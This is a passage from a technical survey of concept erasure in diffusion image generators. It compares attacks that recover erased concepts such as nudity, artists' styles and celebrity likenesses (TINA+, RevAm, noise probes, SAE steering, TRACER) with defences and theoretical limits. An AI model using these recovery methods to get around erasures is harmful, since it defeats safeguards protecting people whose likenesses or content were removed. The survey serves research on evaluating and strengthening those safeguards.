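Here $v$ is the erased model's velocity, $u$ is the direction of $v$, and $w$ is the part of the guidance direction perpendicular to $u$, scaled to length 1. The attack varies only the angle $\phi$, up to 20 degrees either way, and the factor $\rho$, between 0.85 and 1.25. If the velocity is (5, 0) and $w$ is (0, 1), turning the velocity by 20 degrees gives about (4.7, 1.7), which has the same length.

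A small separate network learns which angles and factors to use. In each round, it steers three images from fresh random noise, and detectors and other models score them for the concept and for image quality. The program compares each score with the average of the three and adjusts the network to favour the choices that scored higher. The search stops after at most 15 rounds, or 45 images, per prompt.

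Gao and colleagues tested RevAm on models erased with four methods, including ESD, Ablating Concepts and EraseAnything. In their overall comparison, RevAm had the highest success rate and the shortest recovery time, about a tenth of UnlearnDiffAtk's. With 28 steps, it sets only 56 numbers per image, far too few to describe a picture. Recovering a concept this way is therefore better evidence that the erased model could still generate it than recovering it from an inverted latent. But the erasures may also have been weak, since Gao and colleagues report that methods designed for Stable Diffusion work much less well on Flux.

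### Erasing on the visual side

The defences against these attacks try to act on the picture whatever the text. Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure (IRECE), which Weng and colleagues introduced along with their benchmark, intervenes once during denoising. It uses the cross-attention layers to find the positions that respond most strongly to the concept's name, replaces the latent there with fresh noise, and lets the model continue:

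$$z_t^*=(1-M)\odot z_t+M\odot\xi$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the selected positions and 0 elsewhere, and $\xi$ is random noise. The model must then redraw that region without the information stored in the inverted latent. In the hardest test, inversion on the erased model with an empty prompt, IRECE reduced reproduction of the object from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. The rest of the picture changed little.

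Weng and colleagues describe IRECE as a module that needs no retraining. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, it is part of the sampling program, so anyone with the weights can leave it out.

*Anti-Editing Concept Erasure*, or *ACE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), changes the model's weights and addresses image editing. A model from which Pikachu has been erased may not draw the character when prompted by name, but a user can upload a picture of Pikachu and ask the model to "add sunglasses". This instruction does not trigger the erasure because it does not contain the name.

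ACE keeps ESD's training for the concept's name and adds a target for the prediction without text. Leaving out a correction for related concepts, the target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}(\varnothing)=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(\varnothing)+\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(\varnothing)\big]$$

The plus sign moves the prediction without text towards the concept. Because guidance moves each step away from that prediction, it now also moves each step away from the concept. In the earlier two-number example, the original model predicted (1, 2) without text and (3, 1) for "parachute". With $\eta=1$, ACE changes the prediction without text to (3, 1). Suppose the instruction "add sunglasses" gives (2, 2). At a guidance scale of 7.5, the combined prediction changes from (8.5, 2) to (−4.5, 8.5), a shift of 6.5 times the parachute's effect in the opposite direction.

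Wang and colleagues erased ten cartoon characters from image generators and then used the resulting models to edit pictures of those characters. The average CLIP similarity between the edited pictures and the character's name was 0.274 for ACE, compared with 0.300 to 0.310 for five other methods and 0.308 for the original model. ACE's erasure only partly carried over to editing, since pictures it generated from prompts naming the character scored 0.175. Three text attacks designed to elicit nudity had an average success rate of 19.6% against ACE, close to the 16.5% against AdvUnlearn, though ACE used no adversarial training.

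ACE relies on the guidance scale staying above 1, but anyone with the weights can change it. At a scale of 1, the prediction without text drops out of the formula and this part of the protection disappears. With an empty prompt, the model follows the altered prediction directly, which leads it towards the concept. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk from empty prompts and try to reduce it by subtracting the effect of a related concept during training.

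In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use pairs of pictures to train the prediction the model makes without text to move away from the concept. To erase Van Gogh's style, they used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each of 100 pictures in that style, keeping the scene and layout the same. To erase a celebrity they replaced the face, and to erase nudity they added clothes.

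Training adds noise to the source picture's latent to get $z_t$ and asks the network to denoise it into the edited version, $z_{\text{ref}}$. The target follows from the equation that estimates the finished latent. Setting that estimate equal to $z_{\text{ref}}$ and solving for the noise gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;z_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The network has to match this target both with the source picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. Another loss keeps its predictions for the edited pictures close to the original model's.

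The test included six text attacks and TINA+, the same research group's inversion attack, which uses no text. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of three of the seven attacks for Van Gogh's style. Lower FID is better.

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 60 | 76 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 32 | 8 | 60 | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 |
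| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

For Taylor Swift's likeness, TINA+ succeeded 94% of the time against STEREO and 6% against VisualErase. For nudity, it succeeded 47.5% of the time against STEREO and never against VisualErase. Xiang and colleagues judged nudity with a vision-language model because NudeNet often flagged censored or harmless pictures as nudity, which may also have inflated IVO's results.

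Training on the empty prompt provided most of the protection against TINA+. The attack still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases when Xiang and colleagues trained only on the source prompts, compared with 2% when they trained only on the empty prompt, though the latter raised the FID to 25.3. Using both brought the rate to zero, and the loss that preserves other content lowered the FID to 14.7. Updating only the cross-attention key and value matrices, which UCE edits, weakened the defense, and TINA+ succeeded in 46% of cases even with the full training objective.

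VisualErase is built into the weights, unlike IRECE, and does not depend on the guidance scale, unlike ACE. It has the best results so far against inversion, but the team that developed it also designed the only inversion attack in the test and trained the model on the same text-free prediction that the attack uses. The seven attacks tested did not include IVO, Recall or RevAm. The style test had only 50 cases, too few to rule out a true success rate of several percent.

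## Control experiments on what a recovered image proves

TINA+ recovers erased concepts without any text, but it uses a picture of the concept and searches for starting noise, made up of 16,384 adjustable numbers, that reconstructs the picture. In their paper on the first version, TINA, earlier in 2026, Xiang and colleagues called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists in the erased model. But the recovered image might instead come from the picture given to the attack. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to run the same search on a model that cannot have learned the concept, as a negative control.

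### Why every picture has a starting noise

Reversing one DDIM step without a prompt means finding the noisier latent $z_t$ that satisfies

$$z_t=C_1\,z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants from the noise schedule. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The equation has exactly one solution if $C_2$ times the steepest rate at which the prediction changes with the latent is below 1. As the steps get smaller, $C_2$ approaches zero, so an ideal sampler that takes very many tiny steps is reversible from any latent. This argument does not depend on what the network has learned.

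As an extreme example, suppose a network always predicts zero noise. Each backward step then multiplies the latent by $C_1$, and the "starting noise" is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$, a very faint copy of the picture. Sampling undoes the multiplications and returns the picture exactly, although the network contains no information about it.

The existence of a starting noise that produces a picture of a concept is therefore no evidence that the model has kept that concept. How likely the noise is, which Rusanovsky and colleagues measured, matters more, as does whether the path from noise to picture resembles ordinary denoising.

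A search for a learned text embedding has far fewer numbers to adjust, only 768 for one invented word. Pham and colleagues generated 500 pictures per object from a single learned word, so the word could not have stored the individual pictures. But it could still have supplied a description of the object. Textual inversion was designed to let people generate pictures of their own possessions, which a model would not have seen in training. A vector that combined fabric, ropes and sky might produce something like a parachute even in a model that had never learned what a parachute was.

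### Recovering a style from an untrained network

At each of 50 noise levels, TINA takes the estimate from plain DDIM inversion and improves it with 25 gradient steps, reducing

$$\lVert C_1\,z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\rVert_2^2$$

After ESD erased the concept of a tench (a fish), TINA recovered it in 70% of cases. The recovery rate was 46% with too few gradient steps and 30% for plain inversion with a text prompt.

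In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues published TINA+, which included the missing negative control. They replaced Stable Diffusion's denoising network with a randomly initialized one, so that any success would be a false positive, and tried to recover 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style "recovered" (%) | Taylor Swift "recovered" (%) |
|---|---|---|
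| Plain DDIM inversion | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA with a noised picture as its starting point | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

TINA's more accurate inversion made the false positives worse. TINA had recovered Van Gogh's style from an ESD model in 70% of cases, only slightly more than the 60% for a network that had learned nothing. The original TINA results were therefore weak evidence that erased models retain concepts. The same doubt applies to other tests that reconstruct an inverted picture without checking the path, including those by Weng and colleagues, which had success rates above 90% with an empty prompt.

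### The energy score

TINA+ checks whether the latent grows along the path as it would if someone were adding real noise. Xiang and colleagues call the squared length of a latent, $\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2$, its energy. A noisy latent is $z_t=a\,z_0+b\,\epsilon$, with $a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $b=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so its energy is

$$\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2=a^2\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2+2ab\,(z_0\cdot\epsilon)+b^2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2^2$$

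The middle term averages zero, because random noise is as likely to point towards the picture as away from it. The squared length of the noise averages $D$, the number of entries in the latent. Since $a^2=\bar\alpha_t$ and $b^2=1-\bar\alpha_t$, the expected energy is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

The middle term has variance $4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2$ and the last has variance $2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D$. They are uncorrelated, so the total variance $v_t$ is their sum. The energy score measures how far a latent is from the expected energy, in standard deviations:

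$$r_t=\frac{\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

In a made-up case, $D=16{,}384$, the picture's latent has an energy of 12,000, and the noise level is set so that $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$. The expected energy is 6,000 + 8,192 = 14,192. The variance is 12,000 + 8,192 = 20,192, so one standard deviation is about 142. A latent with an energy of 14,000 scores −1.4, which is unremarkable. The network that always predicts zero would produce a latent with an energy of 6,000, which scores about −58.

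TINA+ adds the penalty $\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$ to TINA's objective. In the example, the penalty is zero for the first latent and about 2,270 for the second. It applies only to latents with too little energy, because the energy of the untrained network's latents fell along the path when it should have risen. The energy of the original Stable Diffusion's latents roughly followed the expected curve.

The score is unreliable near the clean picture, where the variance is tiny. TINA+ therefore skips the first tenth of the noise levels by adding random noise to the picture and starting from there. Many false positives remained with this change alone, as the third row of the table shows.

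### What TINA+ recovered from erased models

The new constraint hardly reduced success on erased models. For Van Gogh's style, the average success rate across eight erasure methods was 69.5% for TINA and 66.8% for TINA+. On the untrained network, the constraint reduced the rate from 60% to zero. The next table shows averages across eight erasure methods for each concept.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | TINA+ (%) |
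|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.48 | 91.74 |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9 | 66.8 |
| Church | 49.75 | 89.50 |
| Garbage truck | 39.25 | 79.25 |
| Parachute | 56.75 | 88.50 |
| Tench | 32.25 | 75.00 |

TINA+ had its largest advantage over text attacks on models trained to resist those attacks. After STEREO erased three celebrities, all five text attacks failed completely, while TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, a generator that uses a transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's network. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, prompts produced none, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

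The nudity results are less certain. TINA+ succeeded in 97.46% of attempts against STEREO with NudeNet as the image classifier. The rate was 47.5% in the VisualErase experiments, where the same research group used a vision-language model as the classifier.

The control produced no false positives in 50 attempts, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Xiang and colleagues also designed the penalty after seeing how an untrained network failed, then tested it on an untrained network. The penalty constrains only the length of the latent, so a latent of normal length could still contain an outline of the picture.

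### A trained model that never saw the concept

An untrained network cannot draw anything, so it differs from an erased model in much more than its knowledge of one concept. A better control would be a model trained normally on pictures that never included the concept. It would have learned edges, textures, faces and lighting, and because it could remove noise properly, its latents would probably keep a normal energy. It might then reconstruct a parachute from well-chosen noise even though its training data contained no parachutes.

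The TINA+ experiments do not test the method on a model that was never trained on the erased concept, although models trained on filtered data could make this test possible. If TINA+ usually failed on such a model, its recoveries from erased models would be strong evidence of retained knowledge, but they would not be evidence if it succeeded equally often on both.

Xiang and colleagues could have run a similar test when they first tried TINA on PixArt. They had planned to use the tench but switched to the parachute because PixArt could not generate a tench. Inverting pictures of tench anyway would have measured how often the attack reconstructs something that a working generator cannot draw from its name. The result would still have been ambiguous, since PixArt may have seen the fish in training without learning the word.

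TINA+ fails against VisualErase, so the attack does not succeed on every good generator. But VisualErase trains the model to move away from pictures of the concept, and a model that had never seen a Van Gogh would not have been trained to do that.

The choice of targets matters too. Xiang and colleagues generated their target pictures with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model could produce them before the erasure. For a concept that a model had never seen, the targets would have to be photographs or another model's pictures, and a fair comparison would test the erased models on the same pictures.

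Another experiment compared the recovered noises with the activations they produced inside ESD models. On a two-dimensional map, the noises for tench, church, parachute and garbage truck were mixed together, but the activations formed a separate cluster for each concept. Such clusters would form if the models had kept the concepts, but they might also form if the noises contained different kinds of picture. The experiment did not include a network without the concepts for comparison.

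### Probes that supply less of the picture

Lu and colleagues tested whether seven erasure methods only redirect the model, which they call avoidance, or remove the concept itself, which they call destruction. They used probes that give the model different amounts of help, and ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 objects and styles.

One probe adds only random noise. After each denoising step, the program computes

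$$\tilde z_{t-1}=(\tilde z_t-\alpha\,\epsilon_D)+\eta\,\epsilon$$

where $\alpha\,\epsilon_D$ is what the ordinary step removes and $\eta\,\epsilon$ is fresh noise, usually more than a sampler would add. If the erasure has only turned the path away from the concept, the extra noise may push the latent onto a nearby path that still leads there. The program tries 24 noise settings for each prompt and keeps the picture that CLIP rates closest to the concept.

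In a second probe, diffusion completion, the original model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The table also includes two text searches, textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk. Each figure is the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the concept.

| Erasure method | Extra noise, best of 24 | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
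|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |
| Task vector | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |

The noise probe gives the clearest evidence that a model kept the concept, because random noise contains no information about parachutes and CLIP only chooses among finished pictures. With ESD-x, a parachute or other erased concept appeared in the chosen picture 30.7% of the time, so the weights could still produce it. The probe is a weak attack, however. If CLIP always picked a successful picture when there was one, a success rate of 1.5% per picture would give about 30% for the best of 24.

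Some of this effect appears without a special probe. The deterministic sampler produced the erased concepts close to 0% of the time. The DDIM sampler with the ordinary amount of fresh noise at each step produced them 20.6% of the time for ESD-x, 18.3% for UCE and 13.8% for ESD-u. A developer who tests only a deterministic sampler can miss failures that occur in normal use.

In diffusion completion, part of the image comes from the original model, which has already begun to form it. Every erased model received the same kind of head start, but after ten steps, UCE models completed the concept in 62.1% of cases and gradient-ascent models in 3.2%. The head start alone was therefore not enough to produce the concept. General damage to the gradient-ascent models may explain part of the gap, because they were also worse at drawing unrelated things.

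A third probe, inpainting, hides a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and has the model fill it in. A classifier recognized the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, depending on the erasure method, and in 77.7% for the original model. These figures show little, because the square covered only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier's input included the rest. CLIP scores for the hidden part alone, which are more useful, were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. Task-vector models, which had resisted textual inversion, still filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

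The 2025 conference version by Lu and colleagues added a small classifier trained to detect the concept in partly denoised latents. At each step, the program changes the latent to increase the classifier's confidence that the concept is present. This exposed traces of the concept in models where other probes had failed. But the classifier was trained on examples of the concept, so it can supply information that the erased model lacks.

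Lu and colleagues also tracked what models generated in place of the concept as the erasure became stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one similar replacement, while ESD gave more varied images. This fits the two proposed mechanisms. If the concept is gone but the word still steers the model towards it, the model should consistently generate the nearest thing it can. Under avoidance, where the word no longer steers the model, the images should resemble those from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. From all the probes together, they conclude that most current methods rely on avoidance.

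### The price of robustness

The erasure methods that best resisted these probes also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Textual inversion recovered the erased concept in 71.2% of images with UCE and 6.3% with STEREO, while accuracy on unrelated concepts was 75.0% with UCE and only 52.8% with STEREO. None of the seven methods kept recovery by textual inversion below 10% while scoring above 61% on unrelated concepts.

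General damage to the model explains only part of STEREO's resistance. If STEREO had reduced the model's ability to draw the erased concept by the same proportion as its ability to draw unrelated concepts, textual inversion would have recovered the erased concept in about 50% of images. The actual rate was 6.3%, so the erasure mostly affected its target. The test measures damage to everyday pictures only roughly, because the unrelated concepts were just the other 12 objects and styles, with ten images of each.

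### Audits with sparse autoencoders

Another approach changes the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, but not the weights or the prompt. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of this kind called SAE-Audit. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognizable.

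To audit a model that has lost cats, the program runs pairs of prompts that describe the same scene, one with a cat and one with a dog. It measures how much more strongly each feature responds to the cat prompt, on average, in the original model ($\mu_N$) and in the erased model ($\mu_E$). It then scores each feature by

$$\frac{|\mu_N|}{\text{standard deviation}}\,(1-R),\qquad R=\frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}\ \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

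If a feature's average difference is 4 in the original model, with a standard deviation of 2, and falls to 0.4 in the erased model, then $R=0.1$ and the score is 1.8. Features score high if they responded reliably to cats before the erasure and hardly respond afterwards.

The program selects ten features in each of three layers and combines their original responses into a direction $d$ for each layer. During generation, it changes the erased model's activations $h$ to

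$$h'=h+\alpha\,d$$

The direction is the same at every position in the picture and for every prompt, starting noise and denoising step. For comparison, the audit repeats the process with the same values assigned to randomly chosen features.

Shi and colleagues tested 67 combinations of concept and erasure method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose the three layers by two rules. Under the more successful rule, a detector found the concept in an average of 40% of images, compared with 2% for random features and 4% for features of another concept. The audit recovered the concept under at least one rule in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted material.

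The direction $d$ comes from the original model, so the cat may come from $d$ rather than from the erased model. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding an early version of the cat direction to an ESD-x model while prompting for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without the direction and 3 of 40 with random features. The direction can therefore add a cat when the prompt is for a dog, and Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how much knowledge remains in the erased model.

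The audit still shows something about the weights. The direction is the same everywhere in the picture, so it cannot specify where the ears or legs go, and the rest of the network has to arrange them. The network sometimes failed, producing cat fur without a cat or replacing the person in the scene with repeated bicycle frames. A detector can count such fragments as successes.

The team made some choices in the main experiment after seeing test results, so they ran a new test with the settings fixed in advance. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 new images with the audit's features, compared with none for random features and 21 for the original model. In a separate sample, human raters found both a recognizable cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. The results were less clear in a small pilot on FLUX.1-schnell,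 a newer open-weight model, where the detector found an English springer in 11 of 48 images with the audit's features and 8 of 48 with random ones.

A model may still contain a concept that the audit fails to recover. The audit recovered Van Gogh's style from an ESD-x model in at most 12% of images, while Concept Inversion recovered it in all of them. In five cases, Shi and colleagues copied the original model's complete activations into the chosen layers. This failed in the same cases as the fixed direction, so those layers were probably the wrong ones to modify.

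### Finding out what a developer erased

The attacks so far assume that the attacker knows which concept is missing. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, showed that someone with both the original and the edited weights can work this out without generating any images. Their method, TRACER, begins by subtracting one set of weights from the other. If $\Delta W$ is the change in a matrix and $x$ is the input that a word produces there, then

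$$x^{\top}(\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W)\,x=\lVert \Delta W x\rVert_2^2$$

measures how much the edit has changed the matrix's response to that word. In UCE, for example, the formula for the edit changes a response only if the input overlaps with that of an erased concept.

TRACER combines these measurements across the edited layers and corrects for directions that most words share. It picks the word that accounts for the largest share of the change, removes that share, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when the best remaining word no longer stands out from the others. The number of words chosen is its estimate of how many concepts the developer erased.

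TRACER correctly identified a single erased object in every tested model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including models protected with AdvUnlearn and STEREO. When UCE had erased 20 objects at once, TRACER always found the complete set with no extra words. When ESD had erased five objects, TRACER found the exact set in 94% of models. In a comparison where each method was given the number of names to find, TRACER took seconds to find every name that ESD had erased in groups of five, while generating pictures before and after erasure found only 16.2% of them.

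Such a trace shows which responses the developer changed, but not whether the model can still draw the concept. A method that completely removed the model's ability to draw a parachute would also change the weights. The result matters more for secrecy, because comparing the weights could reveal which people had asked a developer to erase their likenesses. TRACER needs the original weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased names, but for many erased models the original is already public.

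### Why success rates differ between papers

The same attack on the same erasure method can give very different results. Concept Inversion's results for Van Gogh's style after ESD are an extreme example.

| | Xiang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Example pictures | 6 | 25 |
| Training steps | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Test prompts | one short phrase, 50 images | several scenes not used in training |
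| Detector | classifier with 129 styles | CLIP choosing among five styles, with a strict threshold |
| Success rate | 8% | 100% |

Xiang and colleagues noticed that their learned word mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh himself instead of other subjects in his style. The 8% therefore partly reflects a poorly learned word and does not establish a limit on what the erased model can draw.

Differences in the test cases can be hard to see. The nudity rates for TINA+ all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 118, while those for UnlearnDiffAtk in the same table correspond to whole numbers out of 142, so the two attacks were apparently tested on different sets of cases. Shi and colleagues included only cases in which the original model drew the concept and the erased model did not, so the erased models' rate before any attack is zero by design. Other papers include some cases in which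 the plain prompt already makes the erased model draw the concept.

The success rate also depends heavily on the number of tries. When Shi and colleagues repeated the noise probe on their 67 combinations, it succeeded in 4% of cases with one picture per prompt and in 39% when they kept the best of 24.

The erased models also differ between laboratories. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, while Gandikota and colleagues had used 1,000. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered an average of 16.6% of concepts from Lu and colleagues' ESD-u models. In the TINA+ experiments, the attack's success rate against ESD on the four objects tested ranged from 32% for garbage trucks to 66% for churches.

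Finally, detectors recognize some concepts less reliably than others, even before erasure. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in 60% of cases, but it scored only 76% on the original model, so erasure reduced its success by about a fifth. Shi and colleagues' detector recognized Monet's style in just 47% of the original model's pictures, so an attack that completely restored the style would still appear to fail more than half the time.

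## Theorems on the limits of erasure

Experiments can test only existing erasure methods and attacks, but a theorem could also cover ones that nobody has invented yet. Since 2025, several papers have offered such theorems. Some argue that erasing a concept must damage other concepts. Others argue either that an erased concept can always return or that it never can. All of these results depend on assumptions about the network, and several of the proofs have gaps.

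### Overlap between concepts

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that a developer cannot reliably erase horses without harming donkeys, because the network represents the two animals in overlapping ways. They look at the activations of one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising, averaged over the picture, so that each prompt $p$ gives one list of numbers, $\Phi(p)$. The prompts that make the original model draw horses mark out a region in the space of possible activations. The definition extends this region by a radius $\rho$ in every direction, giving $R_{\text{horse}}$. Entanglement is the share of it that also belongs to other concepts:

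$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}(R_{\text{horse}}\cap R_{\text{others}})}{\text{vol}(R_{\text{horse}})}$$

The erasure error $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit, over all prompts, on the probability that the erased model draws a horse. The damage $\gamma$ is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, with every other concept counting equally. The theorem links the three quantities:

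$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The constant $L$ expresses smoothness. When the activations move by one unit, the probability of drawing a horse changes by at most $L$.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit. After the edit, it produces one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so its activations must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the horse region, so prompts for those concepts also have activations there, and the proof assumes that the edit moves them just as far. Averaging over prompts gives the bound.

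Suppose $L=0.1$ and the developer accepts a 5% chance of a horse. Horse activations must then move by at least 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 units. The activations of other concepts must move by 7.6 units on average if $\kappa=0.8$, and by about 2.6 if $\kappa=0.27$. If the developer accepts a 50% chance of a horse, the average for $\kappa=0.8$ falls to 4 units.

Real models may well be smooth in this sense. Across hundreds of prompt pairs, Wang and colleagues never saw the probability change by more than 0.174 per unit. But they compared prompts within the original model, while the proof compares the original model with the edited one.

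The step from the horse region to other concepts is weaker. It assumes that at least a share $\kappa$ of all prompts for other concepts land in the overlap. But $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, and most other concepts are unrelated to horses. If only 5 of 100 other concepts resemble horses, at most about 5% of the prompts can land in the overlap, and the guaranteed average movement in the example falls from 7.6 units to about 0.5.

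The proof also assumes, on grounds of continuity, that activations near the horse region move as far as those inside it, but the stated assumptions do not imply this. Suppose activations are single numbers, "horse" gives 0 and always produces a horse, and "donkey" gives 10 and never does. This fits $L=0.1$. With $\rho=10$, the horse region runs from −10 to 10 and the donkey region from 0 to 20, so $\kappa=0.5$ and the bound requires "donkey" to move by at least 5 units. Yet an edit could move "horse" to 10 and leave "donkey" unchanged. This would erase horses completely and do no damage, which is what developers hope for when they replace a concept with a neighbour.

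In measured edits, erasing a concept also shifts related ones. When TRUST, a method that retrains selected neurons, erased horses, the activations moved by 15.8 units for horses, 8.8 for related animals and 3.1 for unrelated things. The theorem therefore reasonably describes edits that shift nearby activations together, but it doesn't prove that every possible edit must do so.

Even where the bound holds, it limits movement rather than picture quality. Smoothness means that a small movement cannot change the picture much, but a large movement doesn't necessarily spoil it.

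The theorem concerns ordinary prompts with random starting noise. If it were sound, it would apply equally to models meant to resist learned embeddings or chosen noise, because a model that resists every input also resists every prompt.

### Thirteen methods against the predicted boundary

Volumes in a space with so many dimensions are impractical to compute, so Wang and colleagues estimated entanglement from samples. They took the activations of 50 prompts per concept and counted how many lay close to those of a related concept. The estimates were 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles. The ranking was fairly stable, but the values varied. For example, the estimate for castles was 0.77 at an earlier denoising step.

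They then erased each of the five concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen methods. The table shows averages. Suppression is the percentage of images in which a classifier did not find the erased concept even though the prompt named it. Preservation is how often the classifier recognized related concepts, as a percentage of the original model's rate.

| Method | Suppression of the target | Preservation of related concepts |
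|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (without castles) | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |

CPE and TRUST change the weights, and SAFREE filters the text embedding; all three try to protect other concepts. SEOT also changes the embedding, and SAeUron switches off features during generation. No method averaged both above 90% on suppression and above 80% on preservation. Only three single-concept results passed both thresholds: SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castles, and ESD on snakes, one of five concepts added later. Castles and snakes had the two lowest entanglement estimates. Preservation was much higher for unrelated concepts,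 at above 85% for every method except STEREO.

Damage also tended to grow with entanglement. STEREO preserved 32.0% of recognition for concepts related to castles and 1.8% for those related to dogs, and the other three animals fell between them in the predicted order. The trend was slight for the five added concepts, where preservation averaged over four methods fell from 65.0% for snakes to 58.8% for cars.

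These results show a trade-off but do not show where its boundary lies. CPE suppressed the target as well as STEREO did and preserved four times as much, so most of STEREO's damage was unnecessary for passing this test. But the test used no adversarial search, so it did not measure $\varepsilon$, which refers to the worst possible prompt. Wang and colleagues looked for leaks with prompts that describe a concept's surroundings without naming it, such as a jockey at a racetrack. The original model drew the unnamed concept in 58.7% of these images, SEOT in 24.5% and STEREO in 3.5%.

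They also argue that STEREO operates close to the theoretical limit, because related concepts moved almost in proportion to entanglement. Two of their own measurements count against this. AdvUnlearn suppressed cats more completely than STEREO, whether or not the prompt named them, yet moved related concepts less than half as far. The proportionality also combines entanglement from one layer with movement from another. In the layer where they measured movement, castles overlap with their neighbours slightly more than cats do (0.39 against 0.36), but STEREO moved the neighbours of cats three times as far as those of castles.

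### Making pictures independent of the concept

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, treat erasure as a problem of information. Let $C$ be 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 otherwise, and let $X$ be the picture. The mutual information $I(C;X)$ measures how much the picture reveals about $C$. It is zero exactly when

$$P(X\,|\,C=1)=P(X\,|\,C=0)$$

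SCORE trains the generator against a classifier that predicts from a picture whether the prompt contained the concept. If even the best classifier can only guess, the picture carries no information about whether the concept was in the prompt. *FADE* (2025) contains the same result for a similar training game.

To show that erasure has a price, Fu and colleagues give the inequality

$$\mathcal L_{\text{fid}}+\alpha\,I(C;X)\ge\beta$$

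where $\mathcal L_{\text{fid}}$ measures how much pictures from other prompts have changed, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the model. Their argument is that a network has limited capacity and uses the same weights for many concepts, so removing the last information about one concept must disturb others. They sketch this without deriving the constants, so no experiment can check the inequality.

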